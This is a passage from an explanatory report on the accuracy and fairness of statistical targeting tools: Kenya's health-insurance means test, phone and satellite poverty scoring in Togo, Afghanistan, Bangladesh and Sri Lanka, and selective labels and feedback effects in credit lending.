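The reporters did not have SHA's coefficients, and SHA may have cleaned the data or adjusted the predictions in ways it did not disclose, so the exact percentages could differ in the real system. The direction of the errors is much more certain, because any least-squares model with a moderate fit will shrink its predictions toward the average unless somebody corrects them.

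Lighthouse Reports adds that its R² values resemble those in a working paper on the same survey, written by at least one person involved in the instrument's early development. That paper is probably *Social protection in Kenya* (2025), by Ng'ang'a and Khaoya, who designed a proxy means test for the health ministry. Its abstract gives an exclusion error of 25.9 per cent for the poorest 40 per cent, well below the reporters' 39 per cent. But the publisher withdrew the paper in May 2026 at its authors' request, without a public explanation, so neither its error rates nor its R² values are strong evidence now.

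The survey's measure of consumption is also imperfect. Some households look extremely poor because they forgot to report purchases or had an unusual month, and a higher prediction may be closer to the truth for them. If a tenth of the recorded variation were such noise, the rural model's fit to true consumption would be about 0.51 instead of 0.46, and the shrinkage would be somewhat smaller but still large.

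Real applicants also answer the questions themselves, online or with a helper, and may misreport what they own. SHA says it tries to prevent this by filling in answers from government databases. The test on survey data cannot show how much misreporting changes actual premiums.

### A representative survey with weak proxies

The Kenyan case differs from most of the earlier ones because its main harm does not come from missing people. The survey was designed to represent the whole country, and the reporters tested the model on households from that same survey. IDinsight concluded that the survey contains too few of the very poor. Such a shortage could make the errors worse for poor households outside the survey, but it cannot explain why the model overcharged the poor households in it.

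The harm comes from weak proxies and from the decision to charge people based on a single predicted income. Interviewing every family in Kenya with the same 43 questions would barely improve the model's fit, because families with the same roof, toilet and schooling would still have different incomes. Better proxies would help, as would a payment rule that accounts for uncertainty, such as charging the minimum to anyone with a substantial chance of being poor. This rule would lose revenue from some richer households, a loss the government had chosen to avoid.

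### SHA's defence

SHA responded on 6 May 2026 by comparing the instrument with the old scheme. According to People Daily's *SHA responds to Africa Uncensored exposé over varying charges and salary deductions* (2026), the NHIF charged KSh500 to an informal worker earning KSh10,000, or 5 per cent, but only KSh1,700 to someone earning KSh1 million, or 0.17 per cent. Charging everyone 2.75 per cent is fairer if the incomes are predicted accurately.

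The argument has some force even if they are wrong. A flat fee treats every household as average, which is equivalent to a prediction with an R² of zero, whereas a shrunken premium still rises with income. A household with an income of KSh10,000 now pays less than the old KSh500 if SHA estimates its income at less than about KSh18,200. If SHA overestimated that income by 63 per cent, as in the rural example, the premium would be about KSh450. If the estimate were more than 2.5 times the actual income, as it was for the Murang'a couple, the premium would be KSh690 or more.

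But the comparison with the high earner does not support the means test, because SHA can see a salary of KSh1 million on a payslip. The old scheme was also voluntary for informal workers, so anyone who could not afford KSh500 could legally go uninsured.

SHA's figures on current premiums are less reassuring than it suggests. Bosire reports in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions* that 92 per cent of informal households owe KSh850 or less and 45 per cent owe between KSh300 and KSh500, so about 55 per cent owe more than the old flat fee. The figures also do not show whether households are in the right band. A model that shrinks its predictions toward the average would bunch households together in the same way, even if many belonged at the minimum and others far above KSh850.

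The government pays the premiums of very poor households that it recognizes as indigent. SHA uses data from the State Department for Social Protection to find them, which can be hard. According to KEMRI-Wellcome's *Who Is Poor?*, an earlier subsidy scheme enrolled 882,291 households from 2020/21, but only 48 per cent completed the biometric registration, and many did not know they were enrolled.

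SHA also lets people pay in instalments and file appeals. Florence Atieno, a Nairobi resident who had struggled to pay while pregnant, appealed and was refused without explanation, according to Lighthouse Reports.

### After the investigation

SHA has kept its means test. In July 2026, President William Ruto announced that the government would abandon a separate means test for university funding, and Senator Boni Khalwale urged him to reconsider SHA as well (allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026)). Ruto's stated reason was that the funding model had brought universities close to closing, not that it had misjudged families' incomes. As of late November, informal households still owed 2.75 per cent of their estimated income (allAfrica's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026)).

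In the same month, Ruto told parliament that 33.7 million people had registered, though far fewer pay. SHA's report for the period to 31 March 2026 lists 12.6 million informal and 4.2 million formal principal members, but only 4.78 million active contributors in total. Employers deduct formal members' premiums. If nearly all formal members therefore contributed, only about 0.6 million informal members did, or roughly one in twenty. The share would be higher if many formal members had lapsed.

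Overcharging cannot explain all of this. Healthy people have a reason to put off paying until they need treatment, and some families could not afford even the correct premium. The totals also do not show whether the people who stopped paying were the ones whose incomes SHA had overestimated. To find out, researchers would need to measure consumption among paying and non-paying members and compare it with each household's assessed income.

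SHA is meanwhile trying to collect more contributions. On 16 November, it began a month of door-to-door visits to register people, check their contributions and offer flexible payment plans, according to allAfrica's *SHA Commences Door-to-Door Nationwide Registration and Compliance Drive* (2026). Staff could use these visits to learn what families earn, but the announced tasks do not include a new income survey.

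## Targeting aid with satellite images and phone records

Kenya's means test requires 43 answers from every household. When the pandemic reached Togo in March 2020, the government had no comparable data. It had no register of poor households, its last census, from 2011, contained no information on wealth, and door-to-door interviews would have risked spreading the virus. Researchers instead used satellite images of the whole country and call detail records from both of its phone companies to help the government decide who would receive emergency cash.

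### From survey answers to maps and scores

Both methods start with a household survey that measures wealth or consumption. The survey results serve as *labels*, the known answers a model learns from.

To make a poverty map, analysts match each surveyed village or neighbourhood to satellite images of it. Software reduces the images to a list of numbers that describe visual patterns. A model learns which numbers go with greater wealth, then predicts the wealth of every square on the map, including those that no interviewer visited. All households in a square get the same prediction.

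To score individuals, analysts match survey respondents to their phone records and compute hundreds of features, such as how many contacts each person has, how often they call at night and how many phone masts they use. A model trained on these features and the survey answers can then score every subscriber. This is a proxy means test that uses phone habits instead of roofs and radios, and its predictions also shrink toward the mean. Unlike a map, it can distinguish between neighbours, but it can't score anyone without a phone.

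### Togo's Novissi programme

Novissi, which means "solidarity" in Ewe, began in April 2020. People registered on any basic phone and received mobile money, about $20 a month for men and $22.50 for women. The first phase paid roughly 510,000 informal workers in and around the capital, whom the government identified by the occupations listed in its voter register.

The government and GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, then wanted to reach the rural poor. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe the system they helped design in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. It used a satellite map with squares 2.4 km wide to identify the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units. Within those cantons, it ranked subscribers by a score based on their phone records, and the budget covered the poorest 29 per cent of those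 who registered. The researchers trained the score on a phone survey of 8,915 subscribers in September 2020, shortly before the expansion began.

They also simulated other ways of choosing recipients. The table shows each method's exclusion error, which here means the share of the poorest 29 per cent of phone users it would miss.

| Who gets priority | 100 poorest cantons | Whole country |
|---|---|---|
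| Lowest phone scores | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (40 larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, as in the first phase | 78% | 76% |
| Farm workers | 59% | 48% |
| Lowest proxy means test, from a full registry | no data | 37% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |

In the rural programme, the phone score missed fewer poor people than any alternative the government could have used, although it still missed more than half. Its advantage was much smaller in the nationwide simulation, where prioritising farm workers did slightly better. A full registry would have been considerably more accurate, but the 37 per cent figure for the proxy means test is optimistic because the researchers fitted and tested the formula on the same survey, and such formulas become less accurate over time.

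The benchmark for the rural results is also weaker. Interviewers could not measure consumption by phone, so the "poorest" people in that column are those whom a proxy means test predicts to be poorest. This test explained 48 per cent of the variation in consumption nationwide, and a version fitted only to rural households explained 17 per cent. The 53 per cent therefore measures how often two predictions differ. The share of people with low actual consumption whom the programme missed could be quite different.

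Much of the phone score's accuracy came from location. In the rural survey, its correlation with the proxy means test was 0.41 with all features and 0.35 with only the features that record where people make calls. Although the score can in principle distinguish between neighbours, in practice it partly ranked people by area, as a map would.

### Losses before the algorithm

Most eligible people never reached the scoring stage. Only half of rural adults owned a phone in 2018–19 (71 per cent of men and 33 per cent of women). People could share a phone if each had their own SIM card, but everyone also needed a voter card, which an estimated 2 to 17 per cent of adults lacked.

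Aiken and colleagues report how many people passed each later step. The table applies the resulting rates to 1,000 poor registered voters, on the assumption that they drop out as often as other people.

| Step | Share who pass | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Try to register | 40% | 404 |
| Complete the registration | 72% | 291 |
| Have enough phone history for a score | 73% | 212 |
| Get a score low enough to qualify | 61% | 129 |

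The last rate is higher than the 47 per cent implied by the first table because the score worked better among people who registered. Even so, only about 130 of the 1,000 would receive money. A perfect algorithm would raise this to 212, while getting everyone to try to register would raise it to about 320. The people with missing phone histories had probably bought a new SIM card to register or used a spare one.

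The researchers found that the score did not wrongly exclude women more often than men. But they checked only households whose phone number matched the phone companies' records. In a programme that pays by mobile money, even a fair score can't help the two thirds of rural women who own no phone, unless they borrow one.

### Ultra-poor households in Afghanistan

*Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) compared phone scores with a more careful judgement of who was poor, using data from a government programme for "ultra-poor" households in 80 Afghan villages. Residents first ranked one another's wealth. Staff then visited the households ranked poorest to check criteria such as having no adult male earner or no productive assets.

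The researchers matched 535 of the surveyed households to phone records. The programme had classified 27 per cent of these households as ultra-poor, so each method also selected 27 per cent. The phone model found 42 per cent of the ultra-poor households, compared with 45 per cent for measured consumption and 49 per cent for an asset index. The methods mostly made different mistakes, and a model that combined all three found 55 per cent.

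Households without phones were a bigger problem. Among the ultra-poor, 28 per cent had no phone, compared with 12 per cent of other households. The researchers added phoneless households to the test and measured the chance that a randomly chosen ultra-poor household would rank as poorer than a randomly chosen other one. The chance was 68 per cent if all phoneless households were ranked as the poorest. If they were ranked as the least poor, it was 51 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent that random ranking would give.

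Whether households without phones came first or last mattered much less at the programme's actual budget than it would with a larger one. The budget covered about 5.5 per cent of households, and about 16 per cent had no phone. Putting those households first would therefore use up the money on a random selection of them, and the phone scores would have no effect. This would reach 11 per cent of the ultra-poor, compared with 12 per cent if households without phones came last and 5 per cent in a lottery among all households. Giving priority to people without phones also gives others a reason to hide theirs.

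### Phone scores, surveys and neighbours in Bangladesh

The newest comparison, *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025), also tests how well a community can identify its own poor. It covers a 2023 programme in southern Bangladesh that gave about $300 each to 22,000 households. The researchers obtained records from all four phone operators and measured consumption in 5,006 households. They also gathered 12 to 25 residents in each of 180 neighbourhoods to agree on which households were poorest.

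| Method | Share of the poorest 21% found |
|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 52% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | 42% |
| Asset index | 40% |
| Phone score | 32% |
| Neighbours' private ratings | 31% |
| Community meeting | 26% |
| Targeting by area | 24% |
| Random choice | 21% |

The phone score did better than the community meetings but much worse than the proxy means test. Only 4 per cent of households had no phone, and they were no poorer than the others, so lack of phones explains little of the gap. The phone data contained less information about consumption than the survey answers did.

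The test may be unfair to the meetings, because residents had to identify the households with the lowest socioeconomic status, not the lowest consumption. Residents chose more widows and widowers than the phone score or the proxy means test did, perhaps because they knew of hardships that a consumption survey does not record. But residents were also no better than the phone score at identifying households that considered themselves poor.

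The case for phone scores in Bangladesh is about cost. The Afghan study uses a median of $4 per household for a proxy means test and $2.20 for a community meeting, while scoring one more phone costs almost nothing. Suppose a programme spends a share c of its budget on surveys, and 52 per cent of its grants then reach poor households, compared with 32 per cent under a phone score. The two methods reach equally many poor households when

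(1 − c) × 52 = 32

so c is about 38 per cent. At $4 per household, the phone score does better only if the total budget is below roughly $10 per household screened. The Bangladeshi programme had about $62, so the survey was worth its price. This calculation assumes that accuracy does not depend on how many grants there are, and it ignores how poor each recipient is. Aiken and colleagues use a fuller welfare model and estimate that phone-based targeting would be the best choice for up to 30 per cent of countries' social assistance programmes.

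### What satellite maps confuse

A national poverty map can look accurate because it separates cities from countryside. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, tested this in ten countries, including Nigeria, Kenya, India, Mexico and the United States. In each country, they trained a model on three quarters of the surveyed areas and used it to predict wealth in the rest.

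The rank correlation between predicted and measured wealth was 0.71 to 0.83 for whole countries, 0.51 to 0.74 among urban areas alone, and 0.40 to 0.82 among rural areas alone. In every country, the urban correlation, the rural one, or both were substantially below the national figure. Roads and dense buildings are easy to see in satellite images, and towns are richer on average, so a model can do well nationally by detecting towns. An informal settlement full of concrete buildings may then look as prosperous as the district next to it.

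The researchers simulated aid for the poorest 20 per cent of areas. Using the maps, they identified 54 to 71 per cent of these areas in nationwide programmes, 46 to 65 per cent of the poorest urban areas in urban programmes, and 38 to 73 per cent of the poorest rural areas in rural programmes.

The maps also changed how much aid went to the countryside. In eight countries, the rural share was 1 to 5 percentage points too low, largely because shrinkage toward the average made poor rural areas look richer and wealthy urban areas look poorer. In the Philippines and the United States, the share was 2 to 3 points too high. Wealth is less closely tied to living in a city there, and the models apparently missed poor people in cities.

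One repair shifts all urban predictions by one amount and all rural predictions by another, so that each group's average matches the survey. This sent more aid to rural areas in every country, which corrected the allocation in several but made it worse in the Philippines and the United States. A second repair sets separate cut-offs for urban and rural areas so that each group gets its correct share of aid. It brought the allocation close to the correct one in all ten countries.

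Both repairs require reliable information on which areas are urban, and neither helped much when the researchers predicted this from satellite images. The repairs also don't change how areas rank within a city, so a poor neighbourhood that ranks below a richer one for aid will still rank below it afterwards.

### Judging a map at a fixed budget

A poverty map can have a small average error and still misidentify the few areas that a programme has the budget to help. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts how many of the k areas with the lowest predicted wealth are among the k that are actually poorest, where k is the number of areas the programme can serve. Because the two sets are the same size, for each of the k poorest areas that the programme misses, it serves a richer one by mistake.

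They applied this test to 13,985 local divisions in Sri Lanka, using phone and satellite data from 2013 and an asset index from the 2012 census. If the budget covered a quarter of the divisions, choosing them with the best models would include 83 per cent of the poorest quarter, compared with 45 per cent if the divisions with the least light at night were chosen.

Accuracy depended heavily on how similar the test areas were to the training areas. The 83 per cent comes from a test that kept most neighbouring divisions on the same side of the split between training and test data. Splitting the divisions at random gave 87 per cent. When the researchers left a whole province out of the training data and ranked the divisions within it, the model found 94 per cent of the poorest quarter in the wealthy Western Province but only 46 per cent in the Northern Province, which suffered most from the civil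 war.

The very poorest places were also harder to find. Sri Lanka has 331 Divisional Secretariat areas, each containing many local divisions. The model identified 86 per cent of the 25 poorest areas, but only 55 per cent of the 100 poorest local divisions.

Algama and colleagues use the term *spatial isolation bias* for larger errors in places that are much richer or poorer than their surroundings. They measure isolation as the difference between a division's asset index and the average of its eight nearest neighbours. Errors were 10.8 per cent larger in the most isolated third of divisions than in the least isolated third, but the overall correlation between isolation and error was only 0.08. The measure includes rich enclaves in poor districts as well as poor enclaves in rich districts, which are the natural concern here. The link was somewhat stronger for models that used only satellite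 data, perhaps because landscapes change gradually from one division to the next. Adding data on how each division differs from its neighbours barely improved the results.

The asset index is a bigger source of doubt. It identified only 17 of the 25 Divisional Secretariat areas with the most consumption poverty. Every division the researchers labelled as poor in the training data was rural, so the study provides little evidence of how well such a map would find poor neighbourhoods in Colombo.

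### The case for using them in an emergency

Togo had no full registry of households in 2020. Its realistic options were to pay everyone in certain areas or occupations, to spread the money thinly, or to have no rural programme. Missing 53 per cent of the poor would be a bad result for a permanent welfare system, but it was better than the 61 or 67 per cent that targeting by area would have missed.

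Dividing the money equally among the 154,238 people in the programme's register would have given each about $26. The researchers compared equal payments with targeted ones, using a welfare function in which an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to someone half as rich. All the targeting methods did better than equal payments, provided the programme chose the right number of recipients.

Phone scores are also faster to set up. The Afghan study estimates that training a phone model takes a few weeks, while setting up a proxy means test typically takes months or years. This matters most in wars and epidemics, when interviewers cannot travel. The case for phone scores is weaker once they can travel, and Aiken and colleagues recommend the scores as a supplement to traditional methods. Nearly all this evidence on phone scores comes from an overlapping group of researchers who developed the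 method, so independent tests would be valuable.

### The surveys behind the labels

Better images and more phone records can't replace the surveys that supply the labels. Togo's satellite map relied on the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) of neighbouring countries, and the ten-country audit used DHS data for seven of its countries. DHS interviewers ask about births, health and household possessions, and analysts turn the answers about possessions into a wealth index. *Poverty Mapping* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 400 DHS surveys in over 90 low- and middle-income countries since 1984, and puts the cost of a survey year in one country at $1.5 to $2 million.

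USAID, the US government's aid agency, paid for most of the Demographic and Health Surveys until the government ended its support in February 2025. Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* reports that the government cancelled a $236.8 million contract meant to run until 2029, which halted more than two dozen surveys. Our World in Data counted 23 halted surveys, according to bne IntelliNews' *USAID funding cuts have disrupted crucial Demographic and Health Surveys*. King's *Demographic and Health Survey (DHS) Data Again Available to New Users* reports that new researchers could also no longer apply for access to existing data, and existing users could not add countries.

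The DHS Program has survived in a smaller form. In July 2025, the Gates Foundation gave it a three-year emergency grant to keep its website and data available and to help complete some surveys. Other donors and host countries are paying to finish selected surveys. New users can register again, and Bordelon's *Good News* dates the announcement that the surveys would continue to 23 January 2026. But Devex reports that the programme has a smaller annual budget, and PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program*, which followed a meeting of experts in May 2026, describes remaining funding gaps.

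Satellite maps are more exposed to these cuts than phone scores. The phone models in Togo, Afghanistan and Bangladesh were trained on separate surveys, which a government or research team can commission for a single programme. But those surveys need to be recent. In Togo, using a survey and phone records that were about 18 months old reduced the share of recipients who were poor by 10 to 14 per cent, which would have cancelled most of the gain over targeting by area. About a fifth of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network in 2019.

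Satellite models may lose accuracy more slowly than phone models, because buildings and roads usually change more slowly than phone habits. That advantage is less likely in a growing informal settlement. A ministry could make a map from new images every year, but without a recent survey it could not tell whether the maps were becoming less accurate.

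## Lending to unregistered traders when outcomes are seen only for past borrowers

A lender has to make loans before it can train a repayment model, because nobody can observe how a person would have repaid a loan they never received. A government training a poverty model does not have this problem, because it can send interviewers to any household.

An unregistered trader has trouble getting a first loan. She has no accounts and no credit file showing how she handled earlier debts, and without a licence she may not qualify. *Big Loans to Small Businesses* (Bryan, Karlan and Osman, 2023) reports that the Alexandria Business Association (ABA), a large Egyptian microlender, normally gave loans above 20,000 Egyptian pounds (about $1,500) only to registered businesses.

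Lenders have traditionally filled this gap with interviews, guarantors and groups of borrowers who vouch for one another, but these methods cost too much for very small loans. Many lenders now use phone records instead. M-Shwari, which began in Kenya in 2012, scored applicants with a simple rule based on their use of mobile money. Dozens of similar products followed, and by 2018 about 27 per cent of Kenyans had taken out a digital loan.

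### Phone records in place of a credit file

Björkegren and Grissen (2017), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, tested this idea with a phone company in a middle-income South American country. The company invited prepaid customers to switch to a monthly bill, which gave them about $30 of credit a month. Of the 7,068 who accepted, 11 per cent defaulted, meaning they paid more than 15 days late. The researchers used each customer's calls and texts before the switch to compute about 5,500 indicators, such as how regular their phone use was and how far they travelled. They left out the identity of customers' contacts so that people's friends would not affect their access to credit.

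The table compares models by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen customer who paid. Random scores have an AUC of 0.5, and perfect scores have an AUC of 1.

| Data used | Customers with a credit file | Customers without one |
|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau records | 0.51–0.57 | no score possible |
| Phone records | 0.61–0.76 | 0.63–0.77 |

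The higher phone figures are too optimistic for a lender that trains a model on past customers and applies it to new ones. When the researchers did this, the AUC of the standard phone models fell to between 0.60 and 0.63. Models that compared only customers who had switched in the same week were more stable, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.64, and were still slightly better than the bureau models.

The gain for customers with files was modest. If the company had accepted only the half of them rated safest, 9.7 per cent of that half would have defaulted under the bureau's score and 8.3 per cent under the most cautious phone model. The more important result is that only 6.6 per cent of customers without files defaulted when the phone model rated them as safe as that half.

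A trader's business loan differs from a phone plan because a phone company can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. The indicators may also favour people with salaries. Björkegren and Grissen suggest that a monthly cycle in phone use may indicate a salaried job, whereas vendors may earn their money on market days. If a model associates monthly cycles with repayment, a reliable vendor could score worse just because of when she earns.

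### How rejections hide a model's mistakes

The researchers could test any scoring rule on these customers because the company had deliberately accepted people with good, bad and missing credit records. Most lenders know outcomes only for people their earlier rules approved, a problem called *selective labels*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail decisions, and cites research showing that tests on approved applicants misrepresent how accurate and fair a credit model is for all applicants.

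Suppose a lender earns $15 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $85 on each default, so it breaks even if 85 per cent repay. Shopkeepers and street traders both repay 90 per cent of the time. But 5 of the lender's first 20 loans to traders end in default. This is unlucky but not extraordinary, since the chance of at least that many defaults is about 4 per cent. A model trained on these loans predicts that only 75 per cent of traders will repay, so the lender rejects them all.

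The next year, the lender makes 1,000 loans to shopkeepers. The model predicts that 90 per cent will repay, and 90 per cent do. Its predictions look accurate, and retraining it changes nothing because the lender has made no new loans to traders. If the model had instead overestimated traders, predicting that 90 per cent would repay when only 75 per cent did, a year of defaults would have exposed the error and retraining would have corrected it.

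If 1,000 traders apply each year, rejecting them costs the lender $5,000 a year in profit. It could find this out by lending to 100 of them. If the model were right, the lender would lose about $1,000 on this test. If 90 per cent repaid, it would earn $500 and find a profitable group of customers.

Real lenders can reject far more applications than they fund. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses data from LendingClub, a US online lender. In the 2012 data, 53,367 applications led to loans and 337,277 were unsuccessful. Of the loans, 8,644 ended in default. Without further assumptions, the share of all applicants who would have defaulted could be anywhere from 2 per cent, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, to 89 per cent, if none would have.

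### Thin credit files in the United States

One way around selective labels is to see how rejected applicants repay other debts. Blattner and Nelson (2021) did this for US mortgage applicants in *How Costly is Noise?*, using credit records from a sample of 50 million people. Over 90 per cent of applicants had another loan or a credit card, so the economists could check whether those applicants fell at least 90 days behind on that debt in the two years after applying.

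A widely used credit score predicted these defaults less well for some groups. Its AUC was 7 per cent lower for ethnic and racial minorities than for other applicants, and 9 per cent lower for the poorest quarter than for the rest. Blattner and Nelson distinguish two possible causes. *Modelling bias* arises when one formula fits the majority better than the minority, and *data bias* arises when the records contain less information about some people.

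They found almost no modelling bias. Training a separate model for each group or giving the groups equal weight in training barely changed the gap in accuracy. Differences in the content of credit files explained 46 to 53 per cent of the gap. Disadvantaged applicants more often had few accounts, a short history or a past default, and scores are less accurate for such files. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. The rest of the gap was mostly among people who had never defaulted. It may reflect less stable incomes, which make a first default harder to predict.

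A noisy score hurts good borrowers because the lender shrinks it toward the mean of their group. Suppose a lender approves applicants it rates at 85 or above, the group's average is 80, and a borrower's own record suggests 92. If the lender gives her record and the average equal weight, it rates her at 86 and approves her. If her record is thin and the lender gives it a weight of only a quarter, it rates her at 83 and rejects her.

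The economists then estimated that if minority applicants' scores were as precise as other people's, their approval rate would rise by 8 percentage points, closing about half the approval gap. Nearly half of this increase would come from fewer mistaken rejections. The remaining gap reflects other differences, including higher average default risk, which may result from discrimination in the job market. They found little sign that lenders held minority applicants to a stricter standard. If lenders had done so, the minority borrowers they only just approved should have defaulted less often than majority borrowers they only just approved, but the default rates were 6.9 per cent for minority borrowers and 6.3 per cent for majority borrowers.

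Giving low-income applicants equally precise scores would raise their approval rate by only 0.8 points, partly because better information also reveals loans that lenders should have refused. More data on informal traders could likewise lead to rejections as well as approvals.

The American percentages do not apply to traders who have never had a formal loan, but the diagnosis probably does. A more sophisticated model can't predict much from an empty credit file, so a lender needs a new source of information, such as phone records. Traders also face a stronger version of what Blattner and Nelson call "credit score hysteresis", in which people who cannot borrow now build no record that would help them borrow later. The economists' check on rejected applicants would not work for a trader with no other loans.

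### When badly served customers leave

People can also disappear from a lender's data because they stop using a service that suits them badly. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model a company that keeps retraining a system on its remaining users. The expected number of users in group k changes from one round to the next as follows:

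λₖ(t + 1) = λₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ(t)) + bₖ

Here λₖ(t) is the number of users in round t, and Rₖ(t) is their average *loss*, which measures how badly the system serves them. ν gives the share of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and bₖ is the number of newcomers. The company then chooses the system that minimizes the average loss over all current users, so each group's influence is proportional to its share of those users.

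Suppose a lending app must choose one repayment schedule, θ, for all its users. Daily instalments (θ = −1) are ideal for street traders and monthly ones (θ = 1) for shopkeepers. Each group's loss is the squared distance between θ and its ideal, and a share e^(−loss) of the group stays. With equal numbers of each, the app chooses θ = 0, both groups have a loss of 1, and 37 per cent of each stay.

This balance is fair but unstable. If the app by chance has 1 per cent more shopkeepers and 1 per cent fewer traders, the best schedule moves slightly towards monthly payments. More shopkeepers and fewer traders then stay, and the imbalance grows to 1.1 per cent. It keeps growing until the schedule is almost ideal for shopkeepers, when only about 2 per cent of traders stay for another round.

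Hashimoto and colleagues derive a general condition. For K groups of equal size with the same loss R, the balance is unstable if

S > K × (1 − ν(R)) ÷ |ν′(R)|

S measures how strongly a small change in the mix of users affects the groups' losses once the company retrains the system, and ν′(R) is how quickly retention changes with the loss. In the example, S is 4 and the right-hand side is about 3.4. The balance is therefore unstable if improving the service for one group makes it much worse for another and dissatisfied users leave readily. Offering each group its own schedule would make the balance stable by reducing S to zero. The balance would also be stable if traders had no other lender, but only because they would stay despite a bad schedule.

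The proposed remedy, distributionally robust optimization, does not require the company to know who belongs to which group. The company picks the smallest group share it wants to protect, α. It then minimizes the highest average loss that any reweighting of its data could produce, within a distance of (1 ÷ α − 1)² from the original data. Every group with at least that share corresponds to one of these reweightings, so its loss cannot exceed this maximum. In practice, the company can minimize the average of

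max(loss − η, 0)²

where η is a threshold. If η is 0.5, a user with a loss of 0.3 has no influence, while one with a loss of 1.5 counts 25 times as much as one with a loss of 0.7.

The researchers tested this on software that suggests the next word as people type. They trained it on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, and 1,000 online workers each retyped tweets from one of the two sets and rated the software. They used the answers to simulate how the numbers of users would change. With the robust method, satisfaction among the African-American English group rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the software rose from 70 to 85 per cent. Both figures fell slightly for the other group.

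Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for loan decisions, because the people with the highest losses may not be the group that has historically suffered discrimination. The method also cannot help traders whom a lender has always rejected, because they have no recorded loss to reweight.

Later work studies feedback and selective labels together. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a decision-maker accepts only one type of applicant, and all of them succeed. Retraining on these successes pushes the model to its most extreme setting, whatever the rejected applicants would have done. In the simulated credit market of *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), borrowers' scores rise when they repay and fall when they default, while rejected applicants' scores never change. The inequality in such a lender's records can differ from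 the true inequality among all applicants.

*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes lending to some applicants who fall between the usual cut-off and a lower floor that limits losses. Blattner told Stanford GSB that banks could lend to some people with low scores and see who repays, as some fintech companies already do. A trader with no score would benefit only if the lender's rule placed her above the floor.

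Such experiments also put borrowers at risk. In the South American trial, about 780 customers defaulted. The company cancelled their service and reported them to the credit bureau, so some people who previously had no credit file got one that began with a default.

### Larger loans in Egypt

Even a perfect repayment model would not show whether a loan helps the borrower. Bryan and colleagues studied this with ABA in 2016 and 2017. Their experiment included 1,004 small-business owners who had each repaid at least three loans. About a third of the businesses were registered. ABA randomly offered some owners a loan four times as large as their last one and the others a loan twice as large.

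Before the loans, interviewers asked borrowers how far they agreed with 50 statements about their personality, and tested their memory, reasoning and financial knowledge. The economists trained machine-learning models on half the sample to predict how much each borrower would gain from the larger loan, then checked the predictions on the other half. They repeated this with 100 different splits.

On average, the larger loans raised profits by a statistically insignificant 9 per cent. But relative to the control group's average, profits rose by 55 per cent in the quarter of borrowers with the best predictions and fell by 52 per cent in the quarter with the worst. An earlier version of the paper, *Big Loans to Small Businesses* (Bryan, Karlan and Osman, 2021), reports that the larger loans made businesses in this last group 8 percentage points less likely to survive and harmed their owners'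 mental health.

ABA's usual information would not have identified either group, because models using only standard data such as profits, age and education showed no significant differences in gains. Loan officers expected the larger loan to increase default risk for nearly 45 per cent of the borrowers who stood to gain most, but for only 25 per cent of those who stood to lose most. Success with a small loan was also misleading, because borrowers who were harmed by larger loans did better than the others with smaller loans.

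The economists suggest over-optimism as an explanation. Borrowers in the worst quarter were more likely to say that they act first and worry about the consequences later. Their willingness to take risks may pay off with a small loan, but a large loan lets them take risks that are too big. This explanation fits the data, though the experiment did not test it directly.

The sizes of the gains and losses are uncertain, with standard errors of 21 and 23 percentage points. A lender might also get less honest answers, because interviewers had told these borrowers that their replies would not affect their loans. Since all of them had borrowed successfully before, the results may not apply to traders whom no lender has approved.

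### What neighbours know in India

Neighbours may know things about a trader that a lender cannot find in any record. *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2022) tested this in Amravati, in the Indian state of Maharashtra. J-PAL's *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs* reports a sample of 1,345 households in nine neighbourhoods on the city's edge. Owners of very small businesses ranked one another, and the researchers then gave $100 grants to a random third of them.

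The average grant raised business income by $9.40 a month, or 9.4 per cent of the grant's value. For owners whose peers ranked them in the top third, the estimates were between $24 and $30 a month. Returns in the middle and bottom thirds were statistically indistinguishable from zero, according to an earlier version by Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020). The researchers write in VoxDev's *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India* that allocating the grants by these rankings would have more than tripled the resulting business growth. Masetto and Ubfal, in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the main findings and found only one minor coding error.

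This success contrasts with the community meetings in Bangladesh, where residents were only slightly better than chance at identifying the households with the lowest consumption. Neighbours may find it easier to judge who runs a business well than who consumes least. Their knowledge is also valuable because other sources are weak. In a policy brief on Ghana, Awadey, Boudreau and Davies (2026) note that even machine learning has had disappointing results in predicting entrepreneurs' success from the information that support programmes collect.

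However, people distorted their rankings to help friends and family when they knew the answers would affect who got a grant. Simple measures reduced this problem, such as having people give their rankings in front of others and paying them small amounts for answers that matched the consensus, according to a summary of *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (2022). A lender would need to check that these measures still worked after years of use, once residents had learned how much money was at stake.

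### What repayment leaves out

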